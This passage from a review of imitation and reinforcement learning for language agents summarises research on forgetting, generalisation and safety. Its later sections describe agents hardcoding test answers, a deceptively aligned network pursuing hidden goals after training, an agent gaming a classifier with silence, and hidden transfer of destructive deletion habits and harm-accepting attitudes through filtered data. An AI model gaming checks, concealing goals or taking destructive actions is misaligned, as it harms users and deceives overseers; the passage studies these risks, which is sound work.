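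Self-reflection helped most when the agent had to satisfy several constraints at once, as in planning a trip within a budget. World modelling did well in predictable environments, such as the online shop. In the shop, either method with an eighth of the demonstrations beat cloning with all of them. On ALFWorld, half the demonstrations were enough to beat cloning with the full set.

The explanations helped only because they were based on real outcomes. When the model explained the expert's actions without seeing what the alternatives led to, its success rate in WebShop fell from 47.3% to 25.0%. Direct preference optimisation, with the expert's action as preferred and the alternatives as rejected, raised the success rate to 53.1%, but training soon collapsed.

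Both methods also improved the starting point for later reinforcement learning. On WebShop, ALFWorld and SearchQA, models that began with early experience ended with higher scores than models that began with cloning alone, after the same number of reinforcement learning steps. On ALFWorld, the gap widened during reinforcement learning.

Self-reflection assumes that the expert's action is better than the alternative, which isn't always true. When the learner proposed many alternatives, some of them also led to success, and the explanations became less useful. Self-reflection worked best with two to four alternatives, while world modelling generally improved with more. Like starting partway along an expert trajectory, both methods need an environment that the program can restore to an earlier state. They also explore only one step away from the expert's path, and a 50-turn agent can stray much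 further.

*Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) moved the task of predicting the environment's responses into reinforcement learning. This requires no expert, since the learner's own attempts already contain those responses. The weight of the prediction loss is 1 minus the ratio of the group's average reward to the maximum reward, so it falls as the learner's average reward rises.

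Much of the training signal from ordinary prediction loss comes from tokens that nobody could predict, such as product codes. Lu and colleagues therefore use a loss whose effect on each token is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability the model assigns to that token. This is the same factor that suppressed the expert tokens most worth learning in LUFFY's uncorrected version. Here it reduces the effect of unpredictable tokens. The success rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 70.0% to 77.9% on ALFWorld and from 60.6% to 68.6% on WebShop. At 7 billion parameters, the gains were 3 and 4 points respectively.

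## What copying and reward do to behaviour beyond the trained task

A cloning loss measures how closely the learner matches the expert in recorded states, and a reward measures the result of a task. Neither measures how the agent handles other tasks or makes choices that don't affect the score. Training changes that behaviour too, because the same parameters produce all of the agent's behaviour.

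### When the rules change

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks and tested it under different rules. SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, which here means behavioural cloning. In a card game, the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a street navigation task, the model chose compass directions such as "northeast" in training and relative directions such as "left" or "slightly right" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rules.

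The researchers first trained a starting model by cloning, then used equal amounts of computing for further cloning and for reinforcement learning. The table shows success under the new rules, measured per game for the card task and per step for the street task.

| Task | Starting model | Further cloning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
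| Streets, as text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Streets, as images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The cloned model probably kept choosing compass directions in the streets, which would explain its near-zero score. Changes in appearance had a similar effect. Reinforcement learning on routes in New York raised success in other cities from 16.7% to 77.8%, while further cloning on New York routes lowered it to 11.1%.

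The paper's evidence doesn't fully support its title. When the researchers skipped the initial cloning stage in the card game, every reinforcement learning run failed because the model wrote long, rambling answers that the program couldn't score. Reinforcement learning also failed to restore performance under the new rules when it started from a model trained by cloning for too long. Its gains also depended on practice at revising answers after feedback from a checker. Under the new card rules, it added 6 points with up to ten tries per hand, but only half a point with a single try.

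### Whether the data are to blame

If kings count as 10 in every training example, a model can ignore the sentence that states the rule without doing worse in training. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes much of cloning's poor results to such fixed instructions. Varying the instructions during training removed the shortcut, and demonstrations with written reasoning helped models solve harder versions of the tasks, such as larger Sokoban puzzles. With both changes, cloning matched or beat reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that Chu and colleagues' demonstrations had no long reasoning.

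The amount of data may matter as well. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. Cloning one correct solution per problem did less well, but reinforcement learning used eight attempts at each problem. Cloning as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning had produced, about 39,000, nearly closed the gap, and adding 98,000 solutions with wrong final answers, which may still contain useful steps, closed it completely. Cloning a mixture of 90% solutions from the reinforcement-learned model and 10% from a larger model did better than reinforcement learning.

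Most of that best mixture came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, so the result shows that cloning can pass on general skills but not that it can replace the training that produced them. Answer format may also explain some of the differences. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test where guessing earns about 10%, one clone scored 1.1%. A score that far below chance suggests that the scoring program could not read the clone's answers.

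### Forgetting old skills

A model can improve at a new task while losing skills it had before. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. They trained dozens of versions with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between new and old skills that reinforcement learning and cloning could each reach. As the new skill improved, scores on the unrelated benchmarks stayed nearly the same with reinforcement learning but fell with cloning, most sharply after training on mathematics.

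The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained model, measured only on the new task. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-labelling experiment, regardless of the training method, and 71% in the language models.

Reinforcement learning tends to keep this divergence small because it reweights what the model already does. Suppose a model solves a task by method A 30% of the time, solves it by method B 10% of the time, and otherwise fails. Among policies that never fail, the closest to the starting model keeps A and B in the same proportions, using A 75% of the time and B 25%. Its divergence from the starting model, KL(new‖start), is log(1/0.4), or 0.92. A clone of an expert that always uses B has a divergence of log(1/0.1), or 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting with pass-or-fail rewards,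 reinforcement learning converges to the closest successful policy that the model can represent. The proof uses KL in the opposite order from their best predictor of forgetting, but that order predicted forgetting almost as well (93%) in the image experiment.

A method that cloned only the model's own correct answers forgot about as little as reinforcement learning, so learning from failures does not explain why reinforcement learning forgets less than ordinary cloning. A method that used both good and bad answers from other sources forgot about as much as ordinary cloning. In the image experiment, cloning labels chosen to stay as close as possible to the starting network caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. An agent that clones its own successful games, as the household agent trained from 42 demonstrations did, should therefore forget less than one that copies a very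 different expert.

The fit between expert and learner also matters in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), where a Gemma model that cloned a Qwen expert forgot much more than a Qwen model did. The Qwen clone also beat the reinforcement-learned models on one set of unfamiliar science questions. KL divergence from the starting model does not explain every case of forgetting. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), the reinforcement-learned model diverged more than the clone but kept more of its old skill.

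Mixing old examples into the new data is a simple remedy for forgetting. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a toy model with one old behaviour and one new one. Cloning only new examples drives the old behaviour's share to zero, even though the model could represent both. If a tenth of the examples are old, the old behaviour keeps exactly a one-tenth share. Cloning after reinforcement learning can also overwrite what the agent learned from reward, according to *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025).

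### The safety argument for imitation

Some researchers consider copying safer than reward, for reasons that fit into a short argument.

1. The expert behaves acceptably.
2. The copy stays close to the expert.
3. Therefore, the copy behaves acceptably.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue only that imitation learning probably won't cause human extinction. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and say that very few who did would accept extinction. An advanced imitator should imitate people well, so it should be very unlikely to take control and let humanity die out.

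Cohen and Hutter answer six counterarguments, including one about deceptive alignment, in which part of a network has its own goals and imitates people during training so that it can pursue those goals later. They reply that the network would still need another part to work out what a person would do. During training, the part with its own goals would only pass this answer on, so training should turn that part into something simpler or more useful. They admit that this reply is not conclusive.

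Their main argument also has a gap, because no human has had total power and so no demonstration shows what a person would do with it. An imitator that somehow gained such power would have to extrapolate. The argument also doesn't cover ordinary accidents, such as deleting a customer's database, which are far more likely to affect people who use agents.

The second premise has to hold very precisely for accidents. Suppose the expert causes an accident with probability p, and the total variation distance between the expert's and the copy's distributions over whole trajectories is d. The copy's accident probability can then be as high as p + d. If p is one in 10,000 and d is 1%, the copy could have about a hundred times as many accidents as the expert. A clone that leaves the expert's path in 39% of its 50-turn runs could have a distance of up to 0.39, which is too large to usefully limit the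 probability of rare accidents.

Distribution shift makes this worse, because the demonstrations don't show what the expert would do after the copy's mistakes. The usual bounds on drift limit how much reward the copy loses, but not what it does after it drifts from the expert's behaviour. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) note in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* that a single mistake during learning can lead to completely different events.

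The first premise fails when the expert has faults. A person who sometimes pastes passwords into log files teaches the learner to do the same, and testing the finished program won't filter out those demonstrations. Keeping only successful attempts can make a fault more common. Suppose an expert cheats on 2% of its attempts by writing the expected answers into the program, always passes when it cheats, and passes half of its honest attempts. Cheating then makes up 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.49), or 3.9%, of the kept demonstrations. Most experts for coding agents are now other models, so an argument about how humans behave doesn't establish the first premise for them.

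### When the agent exploits the score

Reinforcement learning can find such cheats without an expert to copy. If the tests check only three dates, a program that just returns those three answers earns the same reward as a repaired date parser. Whenever the agent tries this cheat and passes, the update makes cheating more likely. Reinforcement learning tends to end near the starting model, but this offers little protection because the closest high-scoring policy may cheat.

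A KL penalty towards the cloned policy, like the one that kept Diplodocus close to human play, does set a limit. How tight it is depends on the divergence allowed over a whole task. Suppose a certain bad outcome has probability p under the clone and the trained agent has a total KL budget of K. The highest probability q that the agent can give the outcome satisfies

q · log(q/p) + (1 − q) · log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = K,

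or is 1 if K is at least log(1/p). With a budget of 10 nats, the unit of KL with natural logarithms, an outcome that the clone produces once in a million runs can happen in 76% of the agent's runs. For one in a billion, the limit is 52%. Over a task with 10,000 tokens, 10 nats is an average of only 0.001 per token, so a penalty that looks strict token by token can allow a great deal.

Even this limit depends on how rare the outcome is for the clone, which may differ greatly from how rare it is for the expert. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that an agent can be infinitely far from the expert even when it is close to the clone and the clone is close to the expert. Suppose the expert never emails passwords, and both the clone and the agent do so 1% of the time. Then KL(expert‖clone) is 0.01 and KL(agent‖clone) is zero, but KL(agent‖expert)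 is infinite.

They argue that this problem is hardest to avoid in new situations. Their proof uses an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the expert's behaviour and gives more weight to short ones. Each explanation has a variant in which the expert behaves the same way until some event E, then seeks as much reward as possible. If E has never happened, no demonstration can distinguish the two. If the variant takes Δ more bits to describe, it keeps at least 2^−Δ times the original's weight, and an agent can switch to seeking reward after E with a total divergence from the imitator of about Δ bits. When Δ is 20 bits, or about 14 nats, that fraction is about a millionth. The total divergence doesn't grow with the number of turns after E. More demonstrations help only because simple events that occur in them can no longer serve as E, and this rules out such events extremely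 slowly.

Cohen and colleagues also tested part of the argument on a real model. Mixtral, an open language model, wrote both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student. Reinforcement learning then trained an agent to write the teacher's lines, with a reward based on how positive a small classifier rated the student's replies. A filter built into the agent kept its KL divergence from the original Mixtral within 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies scored a neutral 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences, because after those Mixtral itself assigned high probability to more silence. With 10 nats, the agent was silent less consistently. GPT-3.5 chose the original teacher's lines over the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and over the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time.

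Silence is a harmless failure, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that both the model and its training were too weak to test the whole theory. Reinforcement learning gives the agent practice in situations that the demonstrations never covered, while the reference clone stays frozen. The agent can therefore become better at earning reward in those situations than the clone is at predicting what the expert would do. This weakens the objection that an agent able to work out how to earn reward in a new situation should usually also be able to work out what normal behaviour looks like there.

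Other work attributes the problem to the shape of the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that a KL penalty can fail completely when the reward occasionally contains enormous errors, and that a reward with a fixed maximum, such as a pass-or-fail test, prevents this particular failure. However, the score for the student's replies was also capped at 1, and the agent still exploited the classifier.

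Cohen and colleagues' remedy is an imitator that asks for help when unsure. It keeps several plausible models of the expert and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If one of those models is correct, staying close to this imitator is at least as strict as staying close to the expert. The lowest probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. An earlier theorem by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda shows that these requests quickly become rarer, and that events unlikely under the expert stay unlikely under the imitator. But nobody has found a practical way to compute such an imitator for a language model, and a person has to be available to answer.

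### Traits that pass from expert to learner

Checking the demonstrations doesn't guarantee that the learner copies only what they show. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for a particular animal and had it write number sequences. They removed any that referred to the animal, then fine-tuned another model on the rest. The second model acquired the preference too. An example prompt for such sequences in *Subliminal Steering* (2026) supplies three numbers and asks for 30 more random ones.

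Cloud and colleagues found that the preference did not pass between models with different starting points, and they offered a theory of why a shared one matters. Let both models start from parameters θ, and let the expert's extra training move it by a small step Δ. On any input, its output changes by about JΔ, where J describes how the output responds to each parameter. If the learner takes a small gradient step to match that output under a squared loss, its parameters move in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap of this movement with the expert's is

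Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖²,

which is never negative. Learning the expert's numbers can therefore also move the learner towards the expert's other traits. A learner with a different starting point has a different J, so the guarantee disappears.

Later work found the effect less reliable than this suggests, but also less confined to matching models. *Subliminal Steering* found meaningful transfer in only one of four models when the expert got its preference from a prompt. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found transfer between small models that differed in starting parameters, training data or architecture, though it was usually much weaker than between models with the same base. With the same base model, 97% of learners ended with a stronger preference than any control, and their median gain was 35 percentage points. When the starting parameters and the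 order of the training data both differed, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Sharing a base model brought no consistent advantage in on-policy distillation, where the expert only scores the learner's own text.

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, looked for the same effect in agents. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to delete files and accounts, then had it write 400 plans for 60 safe tasks such as listing records. A filter removed every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "delete" or "wipe". They then trained a fresh copy of Llama to imitate the remaining plans and tested it on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could delete something or choose a reversible action.

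| Llama model | Deletes first, one-turn plans | Episodes ending in destruction, up to eight turns |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Cloned an expert trained on reversible actions | 6.9% | 11.2% |
| Cloned the deleting expert | 35.5% | 33.9% |

The size of the effect is very uncertain. Three training runs gave deletion rates of 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% on the one-turn plans. The effect was weaker when a Qwen model copied the Llama expert, with a deletion rate of 25.5%, compared with 16.2% without fine-tuning. The demonstrations were also single plans of about ten words, far shorter than the trajectories that coding agents copy. On tasks that explicitly forbade destruction, the learners nearly always obeyed.

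Dang and colleagues could not find what carried the preference. A second model that checked the plans for destructive intent removed only one of 1,200, and transfer did not fall. The original filter may have contributed. It removed between 39% and 84% of the deleting expert's plans, so which tasks remained could carry information even if every remaining plan was harmless. However, transfer also occurred with larger models, for which the filter kept most of the plans.

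Cloning can also pass on an attitude to harm through ordinary correct answers. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained one version of a Qwen model to accept risks to people and another to avoid them. Both versions answered the same science and reasoning questions, and Tang and Yen kept only the correct answers. They then trained three smaller models, two from other families, to imitate one set of answers or the other, and tested them on tasks where an agent must choose between reaching its goal and avoiding harm to people. A Granite model avoided harm 51.5% of the time after imitating the cautious version and 28.1% after imitating the other.

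Much of this difference came from the roughly 2% of tokens where the two experts would have written different words. Leaving those tokens out of the loss reduced Granite's gap from 23.5 to 9.5 points, but a smaller Qwen learner's gap fell only from 27.7 to 19.6. Learners also picked up the attitude through on-policy distillation, so training on the learner's own states does not prevent this transfer. Further training on preferences made the learners more cautious, but those that had copied the harm-accepting expert remained less cautious than those that had copied the original Qwen model.
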